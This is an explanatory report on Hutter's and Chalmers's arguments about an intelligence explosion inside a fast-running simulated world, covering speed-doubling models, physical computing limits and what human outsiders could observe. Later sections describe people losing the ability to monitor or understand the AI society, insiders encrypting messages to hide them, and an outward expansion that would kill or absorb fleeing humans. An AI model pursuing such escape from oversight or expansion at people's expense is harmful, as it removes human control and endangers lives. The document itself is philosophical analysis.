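# Whether intelligence can explode inside a fast-running virtual world

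## The question and the two papers that posed it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines that are better than people at designing machines build still better designers, and intelligence quickly rises far above the human level. The statistician I. J. Good published the idea in 1965. Academic philosophers largely ignored it until David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into an argument with numbered premises. Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agreed with nearly all of Chalmers's conclusions and then asked the prior question of what it would mean for intelligence to explode.

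In Hutter's thought experiment, a society of software agents lives in a simulated world run on computers that keep getting faster. People outside, whose brains work at the usual speed, soon cannot follow what the agents are doing, and it may eventually look like random noise to them. The agents notice nothing unusual, because their surroundings have sped up by the same factor as their thoughts. Speed has exploded, but Hutter asks, "if neither insiders nor outsiders experience an intelligence explosion, has one actually happened?"

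Hutter likens this to the old riddle about the tree that falls in a forest with nobody there to hear it. The question is harder to answer for intelligence than for temperature. A sealed furnace gets hotter whether or not anyone touches it, and everyone agrees on what a thermometer measures, but there is no such instrument for intelligence. People ordinarily judge intelligence by watching what someone does and understanding enough of it to be impressed. Once every observer who could make that judgement is gone, it is no longer obvious what fact remains. The puzzle therefore depends on how intelligence is defined, and Hutter thinks that clarifying the definition may be the only way to make progress.

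### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", and he declined to guess what design principles its successors would use. Chalmers spells out the step this sequence depends on. If people built the machine, and it can design something more intelligent than anything people can design, then it can design something more intelligent than itself.

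Good's version leaves open how big each step is, how long it takes and whether anyone bothers to take it. Chalmers deals with some of this by definition. In his usage "AI" means artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

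1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these long timescales deliberately because earlier writers had committed themselves to dates (Good expected his machine by 2000). Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half and would have been surprised to see it before about 2040. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think it may come within a decade.

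A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war would be one, and so would a decision by people or by the machines that an explosion is a bad idea. Chalmers keeps the notion narrow because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if "defeater" covered whatever might stop an explosion. A ceiling on intelligence just above the human level, for example, would make the third premise false despite the proviso about defeaters. He admits that a shortage of resources could be classed either way. This ambiguity matters for Hutter's scenario, which depends on a growing supply of computation.

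Chalmers bases the first premise mainly on the prospect of emulating a human brain in a computer. He also argues that people should be able to reproduce the intelligence that blind evolution produced. He supports the second premise by pointing to methods of building AI that engineers can readily improve, such as machine learning. For the third he uses Good's argument, which requires the proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

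Chalmers assumes a measure that assigns every system a value for intelligence. He takes this measure to depend on outward behaviour alone, which lets him postpone the question of whether such systems would be conscious. He also treats intelligence and speed as conceptually independent, so a system that merely runs faster has not become more intelligent. He concedes that the choice of measure matters, because if the argument succeeds on one measure, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of it, perhaps a logarithmic one. The argument is therefore interesting only for measures that stay reasonably close to intuitive judgement.

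For readers who deny that intelligence is a single thing, Chalmers offers a second version of the argument. It needs one capacity that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it can build systems with more still, and another that people care about and that rises with the first. The first might be programming ability and the second some form of reasoning. Unless something prevents it, both would explode, whatever "intelligence" means. Hutter thinks this is a clever way around the problem and mostly accepts it, but he objects that it gives no idea what a society of ultraintelligent beings would be like, and hence what there would be to observe.

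### Hutter's virtual world

Hutter thinks this century may bring a technological explosion. He considers disinclination the most likely defeater, though not a very likely one, and from then on assumes that no defeater occurs. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, counted him among the roughly four of 26 commentators who wholeheartedly consider an intelligence explosion likely, but Hutter's predictions are more guarded. He regards a speed explosion, a rapid rise in the rate of computation as measured by physical clocks, as inevitable in his scenario, but says an intelligence explosion need not accompany it. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Hutter on Singularity*, read him as unsure whether anything can be much more intelligent than a human, as opposed to thinking faster.

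Hutter writes that such a society might come about through uploaded minds, programs that reason from stored knowledge, agents that learn from experience, artificial evolution or even an internet that wakes up, and he expects many of his points to hold whichever comes first. To make this concrete, he imagines a virtual world like Second Life, an online world that people enter through characters they control. In his version, the inhabitants are uploads, human minds that run as software after a brain scan. Life there at first resembles life here, in that many individuals with some freedom of action cooperate and compete over resources. They are also intelligent enough to build a next generation of agents more intelligent than themselves.

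The virtual world's computational resources, meaning its processing power and memory, keep growing. (Hutter shortens "computational resources" to "comp" and "virtual world" to "vorld".) The software agents design new computers, robots build them in factories in the physical world, and the better machines shorten the next round of design. Hutter calls the agents insiders and the biological humans who watch at normal speed outsiders. The outsiders contribute less and less to the work because they think too slowly. Insiders experience subjective time, measured in their own steps of thought, so a year for an insider may take a second outside. The explosion is inward if a fixed amount of matter computes more and more efficiently, and outward if more and more matter becomes computers of the same efficiency.

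A world of uploads contains what Chalmers calls AI but not AI+. He doubts that emulation alone would lead to AI+, because beyond a certain point a better emulation of a brain is not a more intelligent system. Emulated researchers on fast hardware might discover some other method, or alter their own minds. Hutter skips this stage by assuming that the inhabitants can build more intelligent successors, which grants Chalmers's second premise and at least the first steps of the third. Hutter's scenario is therefore not evidence that such successors are possible, but it can be used to test whether, given that assumption, anyone would have grounds for saying that intelligence had exploded. Even then there is room for doubt, because a long series of improvements can add up to very little if each is much smaller than the one before.

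In 2026, Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, presented this picture as one of three forms that a society of superintelligent systems might take. The other two are a vast collective of near-identical agents that share what they learn, and a market of very diverse agents. They repeat Hutter's suggestion that the only change insiders might notice is that the physical world seems to slow down enormously.

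Hutter also assumes that everything in nature is computable. If so, a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could calculate any physical process, including a human body, its mind and their environment. A simulation could then, in principle, contain everything in the physical world that matters to intelligence. Hutter says that the assumption simplifies the discussion and is seldom essential. Chalmers needs only the weaker assumption that the brain is a machine in the broad sense of a system whose parts interact according to laws. If the brain used some quantum process that no algorithm captures, as the physicist Roger Penrose holds, engineers might build the same process into an artificial system. Hutter's virtual world would then need a different kind of hardware.

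### The universal AI school

Hutter naturally assumes computability because his theory deals with computable worlds. The theory builds on the work of Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where AI began as a field. In the 1960s Solomonoff worked out how an ideal predictor should learn from data. It should keep every computable explanation that fits the observations and give more weight to the simpler ones. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) combined this theory of prediction with decision theory, which specifies how an agent should act once it has probabilities, to produce a general theory of intelligent action. He was then at IDSIA, a Swiss institute where Jürgen Schmidhuber, another contributor to the school, also worked. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his 2008 doctoral thesis on a measure of intelligence derived from the theory.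 Hutter moved to DeepMind in 2019, according to his *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*. Younger colleagues have continued the work, and *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) presents it as a textbook subject.

The theory centres on AIXI, an imaginary agent that considers every computable world consistent with its experience so far, gives simpler worlds more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward over its lifetime. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so real agents can at best approximate it.

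Someone with this background will find it hard to leave "intelligence" undefined. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, complains that most AI researchers avoid defining it, and he argues that fields make major advances when somebody makes a vague concept exact, as happened with temperature and infinity. The school defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and Legg and Hutter turned that definition into a numerical score. "Intelligence has exploded" then becomes a claim about a quantity. It can be true even if no human is there to recognize it, and faster computers alone don't make it true. But AIXI has the highest possible score in this theory, and it is not clear how a quantity with a maximum could explode.

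In his list of terms, Hutter separates "numerical intelligence", a number such as an IQ result, from "real intelligence", what people would intuitively recognise as intelligence. A steep rise in the number would answer his puzzle only if the number tracks real intelligence. Chalmers's argument also needs a measure that agrees well enough with intuition, but Hutter has committed himself to a particular measure, which others can examine.

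### Two senses of "singularity"

Both papers use the word "singularity" but define it differently. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technological progress that seemed to approach a singularity in human history. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term in its present use in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil spread it with a popular book in 2005. Chalmers found that the word had several meanings by 2010. Some writers mean only that technology changes ever faster, with unpredictable results. Chalmers uses the word in what he regards as its core sense, an intelligence explosion through the mechanism Good described. This sense doesn't require speed to explode as well, or anything to become infinite.

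Hutter defines a singularity as an infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time. Rapid growth alone is not enough, since a quantity that doubles every year is still finite at every date. But a quantity that grows as 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the present time and *T* a fixed future date, passes every bound before *T*. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues note that only this kind of growth leads to an actual singularity, although people now use the word for any rapid take-off.

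Neither Hutter nor Chalmers expects the laws of physics to permit real infinities, so Hutter relaxes his definition. He would count turning all the planet's matter into the most efficient computer possible as a reasonable approximation to a singularity, and his closing predictions include an explosion large enough to deserve the name.

Hutter distinguishes an "intelligence explosion", a rapid increase to far beyond the human level, from an "intelligence singularity", which is infinite intelligence in finite time. Chalmers's singularity corresponds to Hutter's explosion. A proof that no physical system can compute without limit would therefore rule out a singularity in Hutter's strict sense but would not refute Chalmers's conclusion. Nor would it resolve Hutter's puzzle about whether minds become more intelligent when the computers running them become vastly faster, because that puzzle does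 not depend on unlimited computation.

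## How a speed explosion works and what would slow it

Hutter's puzzle arises only if the computers that run the virtual world become enormously faster. He expects this because of an argument that Solomonoff made in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, condensed into a few lines in 1996. The argument starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which people often restate as a doubling of computing speed. Engineers do the work behind each doubling. If the engineers were programs running on the chips they design, each doubling should still take two years of their subjective time, but those two years would take less outside time with each new chip.

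### The doubling argument

Suppose that programs as capable as human engineers take over chip design, starting at human speed. After two years they have doubled the speed of their chips. They now think twice as fast, so the next two subjective years take one physical year, the two after that take six months, and so on. The total physical time is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After *n* doublings, 4/2ⁿ years remain, so infinitely many doublings fit into these four years. Hutter calls this the most compelling argument for a singularity. He points out that Moore's law would then predict its own breakdown, through an enormous acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect. He assumes a doubling time of 1.5 years, so his series adds up to three years.

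Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, wrote the same idea as a differential equation. Let *y* be elapsed subjective time, and let computing speed grow exponentially with *y*. Speed is also the rate at which subjective time passes, so in suitable units d*y*/d*t* = *e*^*y*. The solution, *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), becomes infinite at the finite date *C*. With a two-year doubling time, speed after *t* years is 1/(1 − *t*/2.89), which is the hyperbolic growth that Hutter's strict sense of "singularity" requires. Speed becomes infinite after 2.89 years instead of four because the designers benefit from each improvement immediately, without waiting for a two-year cycle to end.

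The doubtful step is the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of subjective time. Hanson (1996) told Yudkowsky in a mailing-list email that this needed an argument, and that computer power is not the same as smartness. In *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Hanson (1998) objected that the assumption did not fit the historical record. As far as he knew, doubling times had not changed in proportion to the number of people doing hardware research, though he asked the list for figures. He added that no one would expect twice as many researchers next year to double the pace.

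If a growing workforce only keeps the doubling time constant, each doubling must be taking more work than the last. Suppose each doubling needs *g* times as much subjective work as the one before. The explosion still happens if *g* is below 2, and the doubling times then sum to 4/(2 − *g*) years. That is the original four years for *g* = 1 and eight years for *g* = 1.5. At *g* = 2, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra speed, and chips keep doubling every two years indefinitely.

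Sullivan (1998), on the same list, noted that engineers had long used each generation of chips to design the next. He could see why this gave exponential growth but not why it should become explosive. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay answers this well. He imagines giving Intel's engineers sealed computers from ten years in the future, and guesses that the doubling time might fall from eighteen months to seventeen, because better computers speed up only a small part of the work. If the engineers themselves ran on chips six doublings ahead, all their thinking would speed up, and progress by outside clocks would become 64 times faster.

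But the scenario only works if thinking is what limits progress, and Yudkowsky never offered it as a forecast. In his reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky (1998) called it an illustration of positive feedback and said that nothing justified assuming the doubling time would continue forever. Hanson answered that it was still the most technical argument about timing he had found on Yudkowsky's web pages. Yudkowsky later declared everything he had written up to 2002 obsolete. Hutter quotes Yudkowsky for the argument but gives it more weight than Yudkowsky did.

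### Solomonoff's growing community

In Solomonoff's own model the researchers multiply instead of speeding up, an effect that Chalmers calls a population explosion. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with *c* = 1 at the start. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let *R* be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

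d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*.

The community grows by whatever computing power the money buys, and a larger community makes computing cheaper at a faster rate. Solomonoff sets *A* to (ln 2)/4, about 0.173, so that a community of the original size doubles *x* every four years, which was his estimate of the pace in 1985. Together the equations give

d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*.

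Once *c* is large, doubling it quadruples its growth rate, and for any positive *R*, *c* becomes infinite at a finite date. *R* = 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price buys the equivalent of the whole human community. Solomonoff calculates that *c* then becomes infinite after 4.62 years, compared with 11.11 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.51 for *R* = 0.01, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. (Exact integration gives 4.52, 11.0 and 21.4 years.)

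He also estimated dates. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, enough to match the field, would have cost 100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall to 100 million dollars by 2025, the model's starting point. Spending ten million a year from then on leads to the infinity about eleven years later.

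Solomonoff did not expect growth to actually become infinite. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations stop being valid near that point. He claimed only that the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. Even this is a bold claim, because it depends on the part of the curve closest to the infinity, which he trusted least. In his equation, *c* takes about ten years to reach 10 and reaches 100 only six weeks before the infinity, when computing is some 8,700 times cheaper than at the start. At the old rate of progress, eleven years would have made computing less than seven times cheaper.

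In the model, a thousand extra researchers also contribute a thousand times as much as one. Solomonoff suggested in an afterthought that this was too cautious, because the parts of one large machine could share ideas far better than separate people can. But Yudkowsky argues that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred do in a hundred years. Making researchers think faster avoids this problem because it adds nobody new to coordinate with.

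### Adding intelligence to speed

Chalmers thinks a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion would work particularly well together. Suppose that within two subjective years each generation of machines can build another that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and that this continues indefinitely. Within four physical years there would be infinitely many generations, and both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level.

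Speed rises much faster than intelligence, however. The figures here are illustrations calculated for this report from Chalmers's assumptions, not forecasts. After 20 generations, about two minutes before the four-year limit, speed has risen just over a millionfold and intelligence less than sevenfold. By then the insiders have lived through forty years of their own time. Each tenfold increase in speed comes with only a 37% increase in intelligence. Chalmers gives a hundred times human intelligence as an example of what superintelligence might require. Reaching that level takes 49 generations, and the last arrives about a fifth of a microsecond before the limit.

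Nearly all the growth in intelligence thus falls within a very short physical time, during which the machines would have to design and build one generation of hardware after another. The speed at which they can build hardware therefore matters, whether or not the gains would stay at 10%.

### Waiting for the factory

New chips have to come from factories in the physical world, which Hutter expects to produce better computers and better factory machines "ad infinitum at an accelerated pace". The table, also an illustration calculated here, compares this with a case in which building each generation always takes half a year.

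| Doublings completed | Speed | Intelligence | Physical time, no factory delay | Physical time, half a year per chip | Subjective wait for the next chip to be built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 2 years | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 32 | 1.6 | 3.9 years | 6.4 years | 16 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.6 | 34 hours short of 4 years | 9 years | 512 years |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 6.7 | 2 minutes short of 4 years | 14 years | about 524,000 years |

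In outside time, design soon takes almost no time, but the factory still needs half a year to make each chip. Speed therefore settles into doubling every six months, which is very fast exponential growth but never becomes infinite at any date. After twenty doublings, the insiders spend two years of their own time designing the next chip and about 524,000 years waiting for the factory to deliver it, which is longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed.

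Faster minds get past an intellectual obstacle in less outside time. Yudkowsky considers what would happen if chip research got stuck for ten years of the researchers' time. If the researchers run a thousand times faster than people, those ten years last less than four days outside. A fixed physical delay, however, takes up more of the researchers' own time the faster they run.

Factories could improve. If each generation cut the building time by 10%, all the building together would take five years, and infinitely many doublings would fit into nine years. Yudkowsky's equation needs some improvement of this kind, and he explicitly assumes that robotics supplies ever faster manipulators and sensors. But machines can't keep speeding up for long. The tip of a robot arm that moves at two metres a second would have to reach 2,000 kilometres a second to keep up with a millionfold acceleration. Much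 smaller machines have shorter distances to move, and in 1998 Yudkowsky was counting on nanotechnology, the building of devices from individual molecules, to provide them. Even they would have a top speed, and once they reached it, the building time would stop shrinking and growth would become exponential again.

The factory could also slow the growth of intelligence. At one generation every six months, the hundredfold gain in Chalmers's example would take about 28 years instead of four, which is still within the decades his third premise allows. The delay could be far shorter if the 10% gains came from better software. At a millionfold speed, two subjective years last one minute, so insiders who had completed twenty generations could finish the other 29 in half an hour without new chips. Hutter, however, finds an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources implausible even if the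 algorithms improve. How much the factory slows this growth therefore depends on how much better software can raise intelligence on the same hardware.

Economic history gives some support for a sudden change of pace, but not for an infinite one. Hutter cites estimates by Hanson that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after farming began and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson suggests machine intelligence might bring the next jump, to a doubling every month or even every week. Each period has a steady doubling time, as the virtual world does once its factories determine the pace of growth.

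### Physical ceilings

Even with perfect factories, the series of doublings would have to stop somewhere. The doubling argument turns the chip industry into a Zeno machine, an imaginary computer that performs each step in half the time of the one before and so completes infinitely many steps in a finite time. Hutter notes that some physical theories, taken in isolation, would permit infinite computation in finite time, but that modern physics as a whole poses severe barriers to it.

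The mathematician Hans Bremermann proposed a physical limit on computing speed in 1962. Einstein's *E* = *mc*² fixes the energy in a gram of matter, and quantum mechanics, on his reading, limits how finely a machine can distinguish energies in a given time. He concluded that no machine or organism could process more than about 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second per gram. Lloyd reports in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that critics objected that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time. Lloyd starts instead from a later theorem that a system with average energy *E* needs at least π*ħ*/2*E* seconds to change into a distinguishable state, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. A computer can therefore perform at most 2*E*/π*ħ* operations a second, or 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ for one kilogram of matter. Parallel processing doesn't raise this limit, because dividing the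 energy among more components slows each one.

Memory also has limits, one of which Jacob Bekenstein derived from the physics of black holes. *Bekenstein bound* gives this limit as 2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2) bits for a sphere of radius *R* containing energy *E*. That allows about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits for a kilogram in a one-litre sphere. Lloyd's estimate for a computer of the same size is only about 10³¹ bits, since the matter would have to collapse into a black hole to reach Bekenstein's bound.

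No engineer is likely to build Lloyd's computer, because its memory would be a plasma at around a billion degrees and removing its errors would take about as much power as the sun puts out. For ordinary matter he gives a lower figure of about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, which assumes that every atomic nucleus in a kilogram stores one bit and that the forces between nuclei and electrons do the computing.

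These ceilings are extremely high. Hutter quotes estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second for a human brain. Starting from the upper figure, a one-kilogram computer could double its speed about 80 times before reaching Lloyd's limit for ordinary matter, and about 115 times before reaching his ultimate limit. The brain estimates count floating-point operations, which are calculations on whole numbers or fractions. If each takes a thousand of Lloyd's elementary operations, both counts fall by ten. At two subjective years per doubling, 80 doublings would take the insiders 160 years of their own time. With a half-year factory delay for each doubling, about 44 years would pass outside.

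Hutter therefore thinks that the laws of physics allow an approximation to a singularity. A true infinity needs every term of the series, but the first 80 multiply speed by 10²⁴. Using the whole mass of the Earth would add about 82 more doublings of total computing power. In an outward explosion, the insiders could go on to use other planets and stars, though not forever. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), calculate that no civilisation could keep Moore's law going for more than 600 years in a universe whose expansion is accelerating. Hutter concedes that engineering difficulties might end the process much sooner, in which case the result might be another change of pace like those in Hanson's history, or something less spectacular.

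However, more computing power can speed up thought only until signal delays become the limit. Light crosses ten centimetres in a third of a nanosecond, while a nerve signal takes about a hundredth of a second to cross a brain. A mind spread over a brain-sized computer could therefore run roughly 30 million times faster than a person before its parts had to wait for one another. It would reach that speed after 25 doublings. A smaller computer could run it faster still. Otherwise, the remaining doublings would have to support more insiders or a larger virtual world.

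### Doubling times in practice

Hutter's figure of 1.5 years was one of several estimates of the doubling time. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, written in the late 1990s, Bostrom reported that the doubling time for processor speed had fallen from two years to eighteen months, and that the latest data pointed to twelve. Leitl (1996) denied that computer power was still doubling every two years, because processors were hardly getting faster at fetching data from memory and the methods for printing circuits were approaching their limits. Yet transistor counts kept doubling about every two years for decades, according to *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology* (2019), which judged that the trend had probably reached its limit by then.

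Hutter's rate still looked reasonable in 2025 for the chips that run AI. According to Nvidia, the leading maker, its A100 chip of 2020 performs 312 trillion operations a second at the reduced numerical precision common in AI. The B200, which reached data centres around the start of 2025, performs about 2,250 trillion. That is a doubling about every twenty months, and it puts a single chip within the range Hutter quotes for a human brain. In 2012 he had written that optimists expected this in twenty to thirty years.

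But the B200 also draws about two and a half times as much power. Computing per watt doubled only about every three years, half as fast as Hutter assumed. In his terms, part of the growth was outward, since it came from using more resources rather than using them better.

Almost none of the improvement in chips between 2004 and the mid-2020s came from performing individual steps faster. The quickest desktop processors went from 3.8 billion cycles a second to about six billion, which is less than a doubling. Chips improved mainly by doing more things at once. Yudkowsky allowed for this in his essay by assuming that uploads, whose brains already work in parallel, would not yet be using all the parallel hardware they could. As long as that holds, more processors mean faster thought. Once uploads are using all the parallel hardware they can, the speed of each step becomes the limit.

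## What people outside would see

Outsiders would notice the factories first. Hutter expects that outsiders could soon only watch, without understanding, as machines transform matter. What outsiders see next depends on whether the explosion goes inward or outward.

### The inward explosion

An inward explosion doesn't endanger anyone outside. The computer only becomes more efficient, until its matter is computronium, the best computer that physics allows. But life inside soon moves too fast for people outside to watch live, so they would have to record it and play it back in slow motion.

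Suppose the insiders run a thousand times faster than people. A viewer who replays their lives at human pace can follow only 0.1% of what happens. After a year of watching without a break, she has seen one year of life inside, which took about nine hours to record. By then the archive holds a thousand years, and it grows by almost three years every day.

When the speed keeps rising, slow factories delay the explosion but put a viewer outside much further behind. Without factory delays, the first twenty doublings take forty years for the insiders and nearly four years outside. A viewer who started at the beginning has then seen nearly four years of the insiders' history, and she could watch the other 36 within her lifetime. If every chip takes half a year to build, the same doublings take 14 years outside, but the insiders live through about 524,000 years, and the viewer has seen less than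 0.003% of their history.

People can understand a history without seeing most of it. Historians of Rome work from incomplete records, and nobody today follows more than a tiny part of what eight billion other people are doing. Outsiders could sample the recording or read the insiders' own histories. They could also divide the work. A thousand viewers could together keep up with one insider, although each would see some days without knowing what led up to them.

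Whether outsiders would understand what they saw depends on how much more intelligent the insiders are. Hutter accepts that if intelligence has an upper limit and people are not far below it, outsiders could replay the virtual world in slow motion and understand it, but he thinks people are unlikely to be that close to the limit. If the insiders are AI++, meaning at least as far beyond people in intelligence as people are beyond mice, slow motion would hardly help.

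Eventually the outsiders' equipment can no longer record fast enough. They could still monitor coarse statistical or thermodynamic properties, such as the computer's power use and heat output. Hutter suggests these might show a physical singularity approaching, but he doubts that outsiders could connect it with intelligence or technology. To them it might resemble a black hole seen from a safe distance, which would interest physicists but no longer be recognizable as a society.

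People who were there when the project began know that the box contains minds, so this fits them less well than it fits an astronomer who discovers the hot object later. But even they don't know whether those minds have become more intelligent. The heat would be evidence only of a speed explosion, because a computer that runs the same minds ever faster could draw just as much power as one that runs better minds.

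### Conversation across the gap

The insiders might choose to slow down and talk to people outside. Hutter imagines them giving information as fast as people can absorb it, but a human brain can take in only so much, even when connected directly to a computer. People could extend their brains with hardware, but the artificial part would keep growing until the biological part was superfluous, and the person would gradually become an insider. He concludes that after a brief period the two sides could no longer interact intelligently.

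The difference in speed alone wouldn't prevent insiders from communicating with people outside. At a millionfold speed-up, an insider who asked a question would wait 116 days for an answer that took a person outside ten seconds. But software can pause while it waits, and a society of programs could keep a copy of one member running at human pace as an envoy. The envoy would need only about a millionth of the computing power of a full-speed insider, though the insiders might not care to run one.

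An envoy could still tell people only as much as they could absorb. Some people who use AI for mathematics already notice this limit. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) points out that as long as doing mathematics includes understanding it, a person can do it only so fast, no matter how good the AI is, but also argues that people could go a lot faster than they do now. The limit therefore need not end conversation, but it does mean that people can discuss a shrinking share of what happens inside.

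### The outward explosion

In an outward explosion, outsiders have to compete for matter with minds superior to theirs. Hutter thinks they could probably only flee, and not for long, because in theory only the speed of light limits how fast the virtual world can expand. Suppose some people leave Earth at a tenth of the speed of light, and fifty years later a wave of computer-building leaves in the same direction at half the speed of light. It would reach them 12.5 years later, a little over six light-years from Earth. The expansion would then kill them or make them part of the virtual world.

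The slow-motion problem may matter less here. If computers don't become more efficient, the only way to run one mind faster is to divide its work among more processors, and that has limits. If the insiders use the new computers mainly to add more minds, people outside could, for as long as they still had room to live, follow some of those minds at close to normal speed.

Inward and outward explosions can happen together, and Hutter notes that humanity is already building more computers and faster ones. He sees two reasons for people to turn inward. They can design virtual worlds as they like, and the physical places still left to explore, the deep sea and space, are expensive to reach. But an inward explosion stops once all the available matter is computronium. Hutter expects competition to make the insiders want as many computing resources as they can get, and after that point they can get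 more only by expanding. Outsiders who watch an inward explosion from a safe distance therefore can't count on staying safe.

### The argument from noise

Hutter also has an information-theoretic argument that outsiders would lose the ability to understand the virtual world. He offers the conclusion only as a "maybe". Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. A virtual society consists entirely of information and has strong reasons to compress it, for example to save memory and to extract regularities.
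2. The more advanced the society becomes, the closer its information comes to maximal compression.
3. Maximally compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise.
4. So an advancing society looks more and more like noise from the outside.

The third step rests on a standard result. Any pattern in a file can be used to shorten it. A million zeros, for example, can be replaced by a short instruction to print a million zeros. When no such pattern remains, the file is about as long as the shortest program that produces it, a length called the file's Kolmogorov complexity. Mathematicians define an individual string of digits as random if it has this property. Nearly all strings do, since no compression method can shorten more than one in a thousand strings of a given length by more than ten bits.

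Something similar holds for light. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s, showed that a channel carries the most information when all possible messages are equally likely. The messages then look completely random to anyone who doesn't know the language. In *The Physical Limits of Communication*, Lachmann, Newman and Moore ask what the most efficient message would look like if the sender used electromagnetic radiation with a fixed average energy per message.

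They imagine a tube with perfectly reflecting walls, which the sender fills with light. Each possible arrangement of the light stands for a different message. Shannon's measure of information, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each message, has the same form as the physicists' formula for entropy. The most informative way to use the energy is therefore the one that maximises entropy, which physicists already knew to be black-body radiation, the glow that a perfect radiator gives off at a given temperature. If the sender opens one end of the tube, the light escapes and carries the same information with it. To a stranger it looks like the glow of a warm object, and the more power the sender uses, the hotter the object seems. With one watt of power and a transmitter and receiver of one square metre each, placed a metre apart, the greatest possible rate is 1.61 × 10²¹ bits a second.

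The disguise is this good only if the receiver can also measure the direction or position of each particle of light. Most receivers register only energy and timing, and perhaps polarisation. The best signal for them has the spectrum that a black body would have in a one-dimensional world, which is easy to distinguish from an ordinary black-body spectrum. An eavesdropper might notice that the source was strange without being able to read the signal. Lachmann and colleagues describe their work as a thought experiment, because it establishes an upper limit without showing how anyone could reach it.

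The result supports the third step of the noise argument, but the signal looks like noise only to a receiver who does not know its format.

The first two steps are weaker than they look. Compression saves memory but takes time, because a program has to unpack the data before using it. A society that values speed would leave much of its information uncompressed. It would also add some redundancy to detect and correct errors. Encryption may be a better reason to expect noise. Competing insiders would want to hide messages from one another, and a well-encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key, even if the original text is repetitive.

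Hutter adds that information may collapse if a society produces too much of it. A library of all possible books, like the one in Jorge Luis Borges's story *The Library of Babel*, contains no information, because the phrase "all possible books" describes it completely. Directions to a particular book would on average be as long as the book. But this doesn't apply to an intelligent society, because it chooses what to write and its choices carry information.

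### Outsiders who hold the program

People outside may know far more than an eavesdropper. Humans presumably built the first version of the virtual world, and they may have kept its program and starting state. If the world is closed (nothing enters from outside) and deterministic (each state fixes the next), its state at any moment follows from the program, the starting state and the number of steps since the start. The number of steps adds very little to this description, since a hundred bits are enough to count to 10³⁰.

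A later state may fill far more memory than the program and starting state, but its Kolmogorov complexity can exceed theirs by only this small amount. It might pass every statistical test for randomness, as the digits of π do, and still have a short description. Individual files inside a closed, deterministic world that keeps growing can therefore approach maximal compression, but the world's total information can't, so the second step of the noise argument fails for the world as a whole.

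Noise and an advanced society could look the same and still differ in what the physicist Charles Bennett called logical depth, roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest program. A row of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. Real noise is also shallow, because its shortest program contains a copy of it. The state of a virtual world after thousands of years of inside history could be deep, because a short program could produce it, but only after a very long computation. But outsiders can't measure depth from the data alone. Depth also reflects only how much computing was done, so a machine that scrambled a number over and over for a century might produce a deep result without any intelligence.

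The program would be more useful for rerunning the history. Outsiders could do this on a slower machine, stopping wherever they liked to look around. They could save a complete copy of the world now and then and restart from the nearest one, instead of recording everything. This partly answers Hutter's point that recording technology eventually fails. However, each rerun would repeat all the computation since the last saved copy, so the outsiders would need hardware nearly as powerful as the insiders'.

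His virtual world also receives input from outside, because new hardware keeps arriving and the insiders may be able to observe the physical world. Someone would have to log every input, or the rerun would soon diverge from the original history.

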